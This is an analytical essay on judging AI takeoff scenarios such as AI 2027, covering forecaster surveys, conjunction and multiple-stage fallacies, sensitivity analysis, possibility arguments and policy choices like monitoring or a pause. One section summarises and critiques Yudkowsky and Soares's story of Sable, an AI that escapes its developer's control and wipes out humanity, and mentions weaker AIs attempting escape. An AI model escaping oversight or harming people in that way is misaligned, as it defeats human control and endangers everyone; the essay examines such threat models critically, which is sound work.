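Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers on AGI for treating it as something that will simply dissolve human institutions. A scenario that does this leaves out how courts, companies and governments would respond. AI 2027 handles this better than most because each period of its story starts from a world already changed by earlier models, but that only helps if the responses it describes are roughly right.

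### What forecasters expect if the model arrives

Researchers can separate beliefs about capabilities from beliefs about their effects by asking people to assume a capability and forecast what follows. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot study of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed. Specifically, participants estimated the chance that in some two-year period before 2029, *effective compute* would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. For example, training a model with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, increases effective compute fourfold.

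When participants assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose from 20 to 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' from 8 to 18 percent. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. But the experts' median hardly changed. If a single forecaster's estimate changed that little, the forecaster would have to think that the result was almost certain anyway or that it barely mattered, though this inference may not hold for the medians of a small group.

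The groups disagreed much more about effects on society. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration of AI progress raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap.

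Part of the reason is that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

Karger and colleagues ran a much larger study between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast the US economy overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, matches them on cost and reliability, and can finish years of research in months or days. The researchers told participants that regulation or other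 obstacles could still delay its use.

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth in the late 2040s. The last column gives the range from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.0–7.0 percent |
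| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.3–9.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.0–7.0 percent |
| General public | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 2.5–7.1 percent |

Even the AI experts' median is far below the 25 or 50 percent a year that Scott Alexander mentions for a world with superintelligence. The economists expected a larger change in work. They forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 59.2 percent under slow progress. The 4.2-point gap between the scenarios is about 11 million people at today's population. Karger and colleagues caution that the scenarios may differ in more than AI, so the gap isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect.

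They also found that the experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected it to arrive at different times. This makes the step from capability to economic effect a central point of dispute. But the scenarios specify AI only up to 2030, and the long-run forecasts go to 2050. If one expert imagined AI levelling off after 2030 and another imagined superintelligence by 2035, some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be about later capabilities.

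Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for this barely changed the results. Nobody, including the superforecasters, has a track record of forecasting an economy with such AI in it.

Readers can still check the economists' forecasts for consistency. Their median growth rates imply that by 2050 the US economy would be 25 percent larger under rapid progress than in their overall forecast. In the weak-links table, unlimited productivity in only a fifth of the economy would produce the same gain. Anyone who accepts that model and the economists' median has to explain why AI that surpasses people at most tasks would add so little. The economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, but 2050 is twenty years after the capabilities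 arrive, already as long as the shorter delays with electricity.

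## How likely the whole chain is

A scenario argument with six links can be more likely to fail than to hold, even if each link is likely. If the links are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all six hold is 0.8^6, or about 0.26. At 0.9 per link, it is about 0.53. Each link needs a probability of about 0.89 for the whole chain to have an even chance.

Some conclusions need fewer links. A claim about how long takeoff lasts doesn't depend on AI's effects on the world, so including that link would make the claim look less likely than it is.

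The simple product is also correct only if the links are independent. The rule that always works is:

P(all six hold) = P(1) × P(2, if 1 holds) × P(3, if 1 and 2 hold) × … × P(6, if 1 to 5 hold)

Each link after the first needs a probability for a world in which all the earlier links have already held.

### When links share a cause

Cheap computing power would make most of the links more likely. Companies could train the model sooner, run more copies of it and give those copies more experiments to work with. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that compute becomes very cheap, and that each link has a probability of 0.95 if it does and 0.65 if it doesn't. Each link judged separately still has a probability of 0.8. But the whole chain has a probability of 0.74 with cheap compute and 0.08 without it, which averages to 0.41, compared with 0.26 if the links were independent.

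The general rule gives the same answer. Each link that holds is evidence that compute is cheap, so the probability of the next link rises, from 0.80 for the first to 0.91 for the sixth.

Links can also make each other less likely. A company might get the model early by spending an unusually large share of its money on chips, which would leave it less room to increase that spending later, when its AI researchers need chips for experiments. If we know only that each of six links has a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole chain could be anything from 0 (if the links can never all hold) to 0.8 (if they all hold or fail together).

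### Why detailed stories seem likely

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one part of it, though it can't be. In 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

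They found the same pattern among 245 students. The average estimated probability was 2.2 percent for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 percent for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

Different people judged the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The invasion may have reminded the second group of a plausible cause that the first group overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. Someone who reads AI 2027 could likewise reasonably decide that a fast takeoff is more likely than they had thought. But people also make the mistake when they see both versions. In 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to rank how likely various results were if Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72 percent ranked "lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "lose the first set".

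Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher answer to the second question. When the questions were about 100 men instead of percentages, only 25 percent did. Among students who also had to estimate how many of the 100 men were over 55, 11 percent did.

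Readers can try the same method on a takeoff scenario. They can imagine 100 futures, estimate how many have the model by 2030, and then estimate in how many of those futures AI makes research five times as fast. The second number can't be larger than the first.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that thinking in scenarios biases people towards outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. If a chain has six independent links, each with a probability of 0.8, the full story has a probability of 0.26. The chain has a 0.2 probability of failing at the first link, and a lower probability of first failing at any later one. A writer who compares the full story with each of these failures separately will find the full story more likely every time, even though the chain fails 74 percent of the time.

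Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without an elaborate story. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

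Some students also had to explain the event they imagined, and this made no difference to their predictions. So readers who are more convinced after reading a scenario can't assume that its reasoning convinced them.

Working through scenarios can inflate experts' probability estimates too. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent beforehand, but the average total for Canada afterwards was 158 percent. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

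Tetlock calls open-minded forecasters "foxes" and theory-driven ones "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors. Hedgehogs were less prone to these errors because they dismissed the odder scenarios, but strong theoretical commitments can also make experts too dismissive. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) found that experts with such commitments were more likely to reject the idea that events they could already explain had nearly turned out differently.

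After reading a scenario, people can check their estimates by writing down probabilities for a takeoff of under a year, one to five years, more than five years, and no takeoff. If these add up to more than 100 percent, at least one is too high.

### Splitting an outcome until it looks unlikely

The opposite error is to divide an outcome into many steps and get a misleadingly small probability by multiplying them. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the *multiple-stage fallacy*, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, quotes his explanation. Yudkowsky's main point is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, when he should have imagined what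 he would believe after Trump got through the earlier ones.

The number of steps can also distort the answer, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1. Suppose a writer gives each of six steps a probability of 0.9, for a product of 0.53. If a critic splits every step in two and gives each half 0.9, the product falls to 0.28, even though the scenario is the same. To match the original estimates, each half would need a probability of about 0.95.

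The third problem is that some steps may not be necessary. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives an idea of how often this matters in arguments about AI. The paper used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. A typical chain had four to seven premises, and only 6 percent of the conclusions had more than one chain behind them.

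One exception was the computer scientist Yann LeCun's case that people can manage catastrophic risks from AI, which rested on three parallel arguments. If the arguments were independent and each had a 0.4 probability of holding, the probability that at least one held would be 0.78. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used a single chain of premises to argue that permanently controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible. The chain includes an analogy with perpetual motion machines, but someone could reject the analogy and still accept his point that no complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Multiplying the probabilities of all his premises would therefore underestimate the probability of his conclusion.

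But an argument can also state too few premises. Koçak and colleagues found that 76 percent of the conclusions relied on at least one premise the speaker never stated.

Counting alternative routes can also inflate an estimate. If someone lists ten routes to a fast takeoff and overestimates the probability of each by 3 percentage points, the sum will be 30 points too high. The routes may also overlap, or all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

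### One takeoff judged both ways

Both errors can occur in the same argument. Suppose the question is whether a takeoff will begin by 2035 and last less than two years. The table lists made-up probabilities for one route to that outcome.

| Link | Judged alone | Judged given the earlier links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current methods could produce a model that does all AI research | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A company builds one by 2035 using those methods | 0.6 | 0.75 |
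| It can run enough copies to replace its researchers | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| AI makes research at least five times as fast | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Returns to research are high enough to complete takeoff within two years | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All five links | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Multiplying the numbers in the first column gives a third of the correct answer, and the second row shows why most clearly. A company can build the model with current methods only if those methods can produce it, so the 0.6 already includes any doubt about whether they can. Multiplying it by 0.8 counts that doubt twice. The third link also becomes more likely once a company has trained the model, because the company then has a large cluster to run it on.

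A takeoff in under two years could also happen if some links fail. If only the last link fails, a rapidly growing supply of chips might still complete the takeoff in time. Giving this a one-in-five chance adds 0.03 to the probability. If the company builds the model but the third or fourth link fails, a new training method might still make AI far more capable. A one-in-ten chance of that adds another 0.03. The total probability is therefore about 0.22.

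Suppose a scenario follows the five-link route but adds that the takeoff begins in 2029, at an American company, after a foreign government steals the company's model. If these three details have probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, each given the route and any earlier details, the full scenario has a probability of less than 0.01.

The class of outcomes that the story illustrates is almost 30 times as likely as the story itself. A reader who gives the story a 30 percent chance because the theft is gripping has made the conjunction error, since the whole class has only a 22 percent chance. A sceptic who correctly calculates the story's chance as 1 percent, and then gives a fast takeoff the same chance, has confused the story with the class.

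The same distinction applies when events contradict a detail. If nobody steals the model, the exact story is false, but the probability of a takeoff in under two years may hardly change. A writer who wants to defend the broader class of stories should define it in advance, including the latest start date and what counts as the end of takeoff. Otherwise the writer could later describe almost any outcome as another route to a fast takeoff.

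### The most likely year and the median

The date in a scenario is one of these details. Kokotajlo and colleagues could name 2027 as the most likely year for AGI and still have later medians because their forecasts were skewed. AGI could arrive only a few years earlier than expected, but many decades later, or never. The table shows an invented forecast with this shape.

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Total so far |
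| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 2027 | 20 percent | 30 percent |
| 2028 | 15 percent | 45 percent |
| 2029 | 12 percent | 57 percent |
| 2030 | 9 percent | 66 percent |
| 2031–2035 | 18 percent | 84 percent |
| Later or never | 16 percent | 100 percent |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median is 2029, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50 percent. Someone with this forecast could honestly set a story in 2027 while believing there was a 70 percent chance that AGI would arrive later.

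Choosing the most likely event at every step can cause a larger gap. Suppose a takeoff has five stages, and each takes one year with probability 0.6 or three years with probability 0.4. A writer who always picks the more likely length gets a takeoff of five years. That is the most likely single sequence, but its probability is only 0.08. Typically two of the five stages will be slow, so the most likely total is nine years, which is also the median.

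The AI 2027 team wrote its story one period at a time, so it could have run into this problem. Starting from a date based on their overall forecasts partly protected them, but that date was also a mode. Readers can therefore assume that such a story moves faster than its authors' median forecast unless they say otherwise.

### Changing one link at a time

A single probability for the chain also doesn't show which link the conclusion depends on most. *Sensitivity analysis* is a way to find that link by changing one input at a time while keeping the others fixed. The next table shows the results for the five-link route, using invented ranges that someone might consider reasonable.

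| Link | Central value | Range | Result for all five links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current methods could produce the model | 0.8 | 0.7–0.95 | 0.14–0.19 |
| A company builds one by 2035 | 0.75 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.11–0.19 |
| Enough copies | 0.9 | 0.8–0.95 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Research five times as fast | 0.6 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.08–0.22 |
| High enough returns to research | 0.5 | 0.1–0.8 | 0.03–0.26 |

Halving any of the five probabilities halves the result, so the probability with the widest range adds the most uncertainty. Here that is the probability for returns to research, because published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Better evidence about r would therefore do more to settle this argument than a better estimate of the number of copies.

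Links that share a cause should also be changed together, because changing them one at a time can miss the effect of that cause. For example, if experiments need far more compute than expected, both the speed-up and the returns will be lower. The result falls to less than 0.02, below anything in the table, when both are at the bottom of their ranges, and rises to 0.35 when both are at the top.

The next step is to write a rival scenario in which the most important link fails. In this case, a company might automate all of its AI research in 2030 and make rapid progress for a few months. Its AI researchers would then run out of easy improvements and wait longer for each large experiment. At an r of 0.5, a 32-fold gain in software efficiency would take about three years, under the assumptions used earlier for the feedback loop. That would give other companies time to catch up and governments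 time to respond.

The rival scenario needs as much detail as the original, since Carroll's results suggest that people favour whichever outcome they have imagined. But imagining several outcomes in detail can also make each seem more likely, and in Tetlock's work the probabilities people gave to competing outcomes added up to 158 percent. After writing the rival scenario, the evaluator therefore has to check again that the probabilities don't add up to more than 100 percent.

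AI 2027's slowdown ending doesn't serve this purpose, because it starts from roughly the same premises as the race ending. A reader who doubts that AI will speed up research as much as the race ending assumes will have the same doubt about the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues did invite people to dispute their scenario, and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives.

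Independent reviewers would be more likely than the authors to test the links the authors would rather avoid. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend giving influential takeoff models scrutiny comparable to that given to climate and macroeconomic models. They want outsiders to challenge the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes. They also say forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

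Their own review falls somewhat short of that standard. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text, though human researchers directed the work and checked the facts.

Outsiders can run useful tests of a model without institutional backing. A Reddit user needed to change only one number in the code of AI 2027's timeline model to find that the starting time horizon barely affected the most likely date.

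## What a scenario can establish without a probability

People who disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is may still agree that it is possible, that it would have certain consequences, or that governments should plan for it. These conclusions need less support than a forecast does, but they all need more than a vivid story.

### Two senses of "possible"

For some systems, such as the global climate, we often lack reliable probabilities and can predict only what might happen. *What's the worst case?*, by the philosopher Gregor Betz (2010), argues that such predictions should distinguish between kinds of possibility. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) explains that Betz defines an event as possible if it is consistent with our relevant background knowledge. The event is a *verified possibility* if somebody has shown that it is consistent. It is an *unverified possibility* if somebody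 has described it but nobody has shown it to be possible or impossible.

Verifying that an event is possible is much easier than showing that it will happen. Betz (2016) explains in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* that verification only requires showing that the event is consistent with what we know. But it isn't enough that nobody has proved the event impossible.

AI 2027 contains some possibilities that we have evidence for and others that only haven't been ruled out. METR's study of Anthropic is good evidence that AI can roughly double the pace of progress at an AI company. We have no comparable evidence for the 2,000-fold speed-up that AI 2027 assigns to superintelligence. Research that fast might be possible, but nobody has shown that there would be enough chips, experiments and undiscovered ideas to sustain it.

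Evidence that something is possible can also support a different kind of possibility from the one an argument needs. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) distinguishes what is physically possible (consistent with the laws of nature) from what is technically possible (something people can build). Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that a company could build it by 2030 with the chips and methods it will have.

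A computer model doesn't show that an outcome is possible just by producing it. Some runs of AI 2027's timeline model reached an infinite time horizon, which shows what its assumptions imply. That could happen in the real world only if those assumptions are consistent with what we know, and titotal's question about what could cause such rapid growth is a reason to doubt that they are.

Planners who consider only verified possibilities would miss dangers that nobody has studied, but a list of everything that nobody has ruled out would never end. Betz describes this as a dilemma between "modal inductivism" and "modal falsificationism", and he avoids it by keeping verified possibilities separate from those that nobody has ruled out.

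Joel Katzav (2025) would set a higher standard. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, he rejects the view that something is possible whenever we don't recognise that our knowledge excludes it, which would make more things possible the less we know. He would call something possible only if it is consistent with knowledge that at least approximates the basic way things are. It is not yet clear that a fast takeoff meets this standard, because nobody has a well-tested account of how AI labour and compute combine in research. Whitfill and Wu's two models, for example, lead to opposite conclusions. For now, a fast takeoff is an unverified possibility, though a few of its early steps have been verified.

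### From one route to every route

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, an invented AI that escapes its developer's control and eventually wipes out humanity. They don't expect events to follow this story, but they use it to support the much stronger conclusion that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone will die one way or another.

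The argument has roughly this form:

1. A superintelligent AI built this way would have goals that conflict with human survival.
2. At least one route would let it kill everyone, such as the one in the story.
3. If people blocked that route, it would find another.

The story mainly supports the second premise. If each step is consistent with what we know, the story is a counterexample to the claim that software could never find a way to kill everyone. The third premise adds that an AI would succeed whatever people did, and one example is not enough to show that.

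Yudkowsky and Soares defend that premise by comparing the AI to a chess program. A beginner can't predict a strong program's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. This is a good reason not to demand the exact route in advance. But we know that chess programs beat beginners because they have done it many times, under fixed rules and with equal pieces. Even a very strong program can lose if it starts with too few pieces, and an escaped AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity. The comparison therefore works only if the AI's advantage in ability outweighs that disadvantage.

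A sceptic might object that one step in the story is contrived, perhaps because a real developer would have noticed what Sable was doing. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a real AI would then take another route. That answer protects their conclusion but limits how much the story can support it. If finding a flaw in the story's route shouldn't make us less confident that everyone would die, then failing to find one shouldn't make us much more confident.

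An objection is more serious if it applies to something all the routes share. Critics who expect AI to improve gradually can argue that weaker AIs would try to escape first and fail, and that people would learn from those attempts. If so, every route would be harder, including the ones nobody has thought of.

### What stays the same when we imagine the model

The conclusion about superintelligence is conditional on someone building it. To judge a conditional claim, we imagine that the condition is true and change only what must change with it. Scenario writers often don't explain what they are changing.

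The claim "if a company had a SAR, it would be years ahead of its rivals" can be read in two ways. If we imagine giving a SAR to one company today and changing nothing else, the claim looks true, because the rivals would still have today's models. If we instead imagine learning in a few years that the company had built one, we should also expect whatever made the SAR possible, such as cheaper chips or widely known training methods. The rivals would probably have those too, so the lead might be only a few months. The second reading is better for planning, because a real SAR will be the result of earlier developments like these.

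A conditional can be true even if its condition is never met. If a spaceship could travel faster than light, it could reach the nearest star in under five years. This is correct, but it is no evidence that anyone will build such a ship. Likewise, a flawless argument that a SAR would lead to superintelligence within a year gives us no reason to expect a SAR.

A conditional claim about a hypothetical model can still help people tell whether that model already exists. AI 2027's takeoff forecast assumes that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would make research 25 times as fast. METR found that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, so either Anthropic wasn't using a SAR or the forecast's figure is far too high.

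### When an "if" becomes a "when"

Nordmann argues that writers on future technology often start with a development that might happen, then discuss a consequence as though it were certain and needed attention now.

In one of his examples, he thinks it is legitimate to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounted to murder. But this can turn into the claim that anyone who doubts that research will bring immortality soon is complicit in murder. People then seem to have a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

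He contrasts this with the response to climate change. When people heard that the Netherlands would be under water within decades if warming continued, they asked whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, rather than debating the ethics of underwater life. Both questions are about present conditions, and Nordmann thinks writers skip such questions when they stop treating a scenario as conditional.

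A takeoff argument can likewise turn a conditional claim into a prediction. It might start with "If a SAR arrives in 2027, superintelligence could follow within months" and later say "Governments have only until 2028 to prepare", which doesn't follow unless a SAR will arrive in 2027. A reader can check for this by adding the condition back to each later claim and asking what evidence there is today that the condition will be met.

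Nordmann also criticised Nick Bostrom's argument that picturing 2050 without human-level AI involves a big assumption, so we should consider the possibility that such AI will exist by then. Nordmann called this an inference from a lack of certainty to equal probability. That seems too harsh, because Bostrom concluded only that the possibility was important to consider. His conclusion has also held up, since the median date for machine intelligence in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was before 2050. But Bostrom could have made the same argument about a technology that never came, so the survey doesn't show that the argument was good.

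Nordmann worries more broadly that ethical concern is scarce, and that people waste it on remote futures while neglecting current technology. Defenders of speculation reply that if ethicists avoided speculative questions, science would lose ethical guidance and some of the most important questions would go unasked. They think people should focus on whatever matters most, which can include an unlikely disaster if it would be bad enough.

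This is a good reply to a ban on speculation, but it doesn't explain how much attention a scenario deserves. That depends partly on how likely the scenario is. Otherwise, a writer could claim more of our attention just by making the disaster worse. The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, but he wants people to clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on, and he doesn't count it as applied ethics.

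### Arguing from what could happen

Many policy arguments go straight from a possible outcome to a recommendation. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls these *mere possibility arguments*. The negative version goes:

- A can lead to B.
- B should not happen.
- So we should not do A.

The positive version recommends doing A because it can lead to something good.

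An argument that rests on a scenario can be sound without giving the scenario a probability. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. He has no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down, because he loses nothing by doing so.

But people can make an argument like this against almost anything. Almost any action could start a conflict that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson therefore proposes two tests to find the possibilities that matter for a particular decision.

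The *test of alternative effects* is to check whether the same action could also have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. For example, someone might oppose insect-sized flying robots because armies could attack with them. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, and war might be less likely if both sides had that intelligence.

The *test of alternative causes* is to ask whether something equally bad could happen without the action. Critics of nanotechnology warned that it would increase inequality between people who had it and people who didn't. Hansson points out that this could happen with any useful new technology, including whatever received the research money instead.

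If the possibilities on both sides are equally plausible and equally important, they cancel out. Hansson notes that this defeats the original argument but doesn't show that we should do the opposite.

### Two arguments about a pause

The table applies both tests to two common arguments about whether to pause AI development.

| Argument | Could the same action have the opposite effect? | Could the alternative be as bad? |
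| --- | --- | --- |
| "A fast takeoff is possible, so pause" | Continuing could produce AI that prevents an equally large disaster, such as a pandemic | During a pause, a less careful developer could build the AI instead |
| "A pause could be disastrous, so continue" | A pause could give researchers time to prevent a disaster | Continuing could lead to AI that nobody can control |

Neither argument passes as it stands. Each side has named a bad outcome that could follow from what its opponents want, but has not shown that this outcome is more plausible or more serious than the outcomes in the table. Defeating the first argument this way also does not show that development should continue.

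Both arguments become stronger when they are more specific. A less careful developer would find it harder to take over during a worldwide pause with inspections of large data centres than during a pause at one company. Someone who wants to continue could give evidence that a particular rival is close behind and would ignore any agreement. The debate would then be about which outcomes are more plausible, and people could look for evidence.

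Hansson describes the same pattern in arguments about smoking. "Cigarettes can kill you" is a weak warning, because someone can answer that many foods can too. The warning is much stronger when the speaker adds that smoking prematurely kills about half of smokers.

It also matters which mistakes people could undo. Governments could end a pause after a year, but they couldn't reverse a takeoff that had killed everyone. Some harms from a pause would be permanent too, because people might die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Reversibility is therefore a better argument for a short pause with a review date than for an indefinite one.

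### Planning for contingencies

Governments can prepare for a takeoff without first deciding whether to pause. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AGI forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to plan around precise dates. They compare AGI scenarios, including ones in which AGI arrives soon, to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which need thorough planning even if people think they are unlikely. They recommend focusing on plausible, serious scenarios for which preparation is inadequate.

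They also recommend deciding in advance what evidence should make governments reconsider. Their examples include AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Different policies need different evidence. Safety measures should respond to new capabilities, for instance, while help for workers can wait until AI starts to affect jobs.

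This advice works because writing a plan costs much less than carrying it out, so planners can wait for more evidence before deciding whether to act on it. But they still have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for, which requires a rough judgment of probability.

The evidence can also come too late. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, only about ten months separate the superhuman coder from superintelligence. A government that checked once a year how much AI research was automated could miss the entire takeoff. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. A yearly check might be enough if r is well below 1 and takeoff takes many years.

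Trying to write a plausible story in which a policy works often exposes problems like this, and the AI Futures Project proposes testing policies this way. If the government plans to step in once AI automates half of a company's research, for example, the writer has to decide who measures this, what happens if the company reports 45 percent, and what officials do next. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the measurement alone would be difficult.

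A scenario in which a policy succeeds shows only that the policy could work, since a writer can always choose favorable conditions, such as honest companies and a slow takeoff. A failure is more informative because it identifies a condition under which the policy doesn't work. Opponents of the policy should therefore choose some of the scenarios.

Even a good forecast may not help officials choose a policy. Sarma and colleagues note that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening reveals little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend forecasting how events would differ under different policies. Two officials who accept the same forecasts might still choose differently because they have different goals or are willing to take different risks.

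### When a policy needs no probabilities

The next table compares four policies in three scenarios. The numbers are invented and measure total harm, including the cost of the policy, so lower is better.

| Policy | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | AI levels off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preparation | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Yearly checks and a response plan | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Monthly checks and a response plan | 60 | 10 | 1 |
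| Ten-year pause | 30 | 25 | 30 |

Monthly checks *dominate* yearly ones because they are better in a fast takeoff and no worse in the other scenarios. If the list includes every relevant scenario, this settles the choice between the two without any probabilities. Dominance is rare because most policies use resources that are wasted in at least one scenario. Even monthly checks do slightly worse than no preparation if AI levels off.

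To choose between those two, we need only a rough probability. Monthly checks prevent 40 units of harm in a fast takeoff and waste 1 unit if AI levels off. They are worth doing if the probability of a fast takeoff is above about 2.4 percent (1/41), even if a slow takeoff is impossible. People who put a fast takeoff at 5 percent and at 50 percent can therefore agree on the checks.

They can't agree so easily on the pause. Compared with monthly checks, it prevents 30 more units of harm in a fast takeoff, but adds 15 in a slow one and 29 if AI levels off. For the pause to reduce expected harm, the probability of a fast takeoff has to exceed a third if the only alternative is a slow takeoff, and almost half if the only alternative is that AI levels off. Anyone who recommends this pause needs to estimate that probability and defend the estimate.

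Such estimates can be badly wrong, even for machines that engineers understand well. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, recalls that an influential 1975 report predicted one accident with core damage for every 20,000 years of reactor operation. Ten have since occurred in about 15,000 years of operation, 13 times the predicted rate. If someone's estimate of 40 percent for a fast takeoff were 13 times too high, the true figure would be 3 percent, which would still justify monthly checks but not the pause.

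Some people try to avoid probabilities by choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. In the table, that policy is the pause, whose worst harm is 30. This rule would still select the pause if a fast takeoff had only a one-in-a-million chance. Its choice also depends heavily on which scenarios are in the table. Suppose we add one in which a less careful rival is close behind, the pause leads to a harm of 100, and monthly checks lead to a harm of 50. The worst case is then 100 for the pause and still 60 for monthly checks, so the rule selects the checks.

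Betz credits Hansson with the point that deciding what counts as possible can matter as much as choosing the decision rule. Betz's own distinction between verified and unverified possibilities makes the problem harder, because someone using a worst-case rule has to decide whether to include the unverified ones. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) also describes the mistake of leaving out relevant possibilities. A reader of AI 2027 would make this mistake by preparing only for its race and slowdown endings.

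Ignoring available evidence about probabilities can lead to worse decisions. Hansson warns against rules that exclude whole types of relevant information. *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* argues that scientists who treat the results of climate models only as possibilities can't correct for known biases. The median superexponential curve in AI 2027's timeline model didn't match METR's past results. That is a reason to give the model's early dates less weight, but someone who asks only whether those dates are possible can't make that adjustment either.

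## Comparing scenarios with what has happened

Correcting a scenario's dates for bias requires a record of how accurate the scenario has been so far. Such a record is fairly easy to compile for AI 2027, because it contains many claims that give a date and an observable result.

A grader can turn a numerical claim into a *pace*:

pace = time the scenario allows for a change / time the change actually takes

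A pace of 1 means events are happening as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means they are happening half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, in October, so the pace was about 0.33.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. The table gives some of their results. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems.

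| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85 percent, up from 72 | 74.5 percent |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably nothing much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |
| Speed-up of software research from AI | Rising from the start | Behind schedule |

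They estimated the overall pace of the numerical predictions at about 65 percent. The combined figures they showed ranged from 58 to 66 percent, depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they considered these figures a worse guide.

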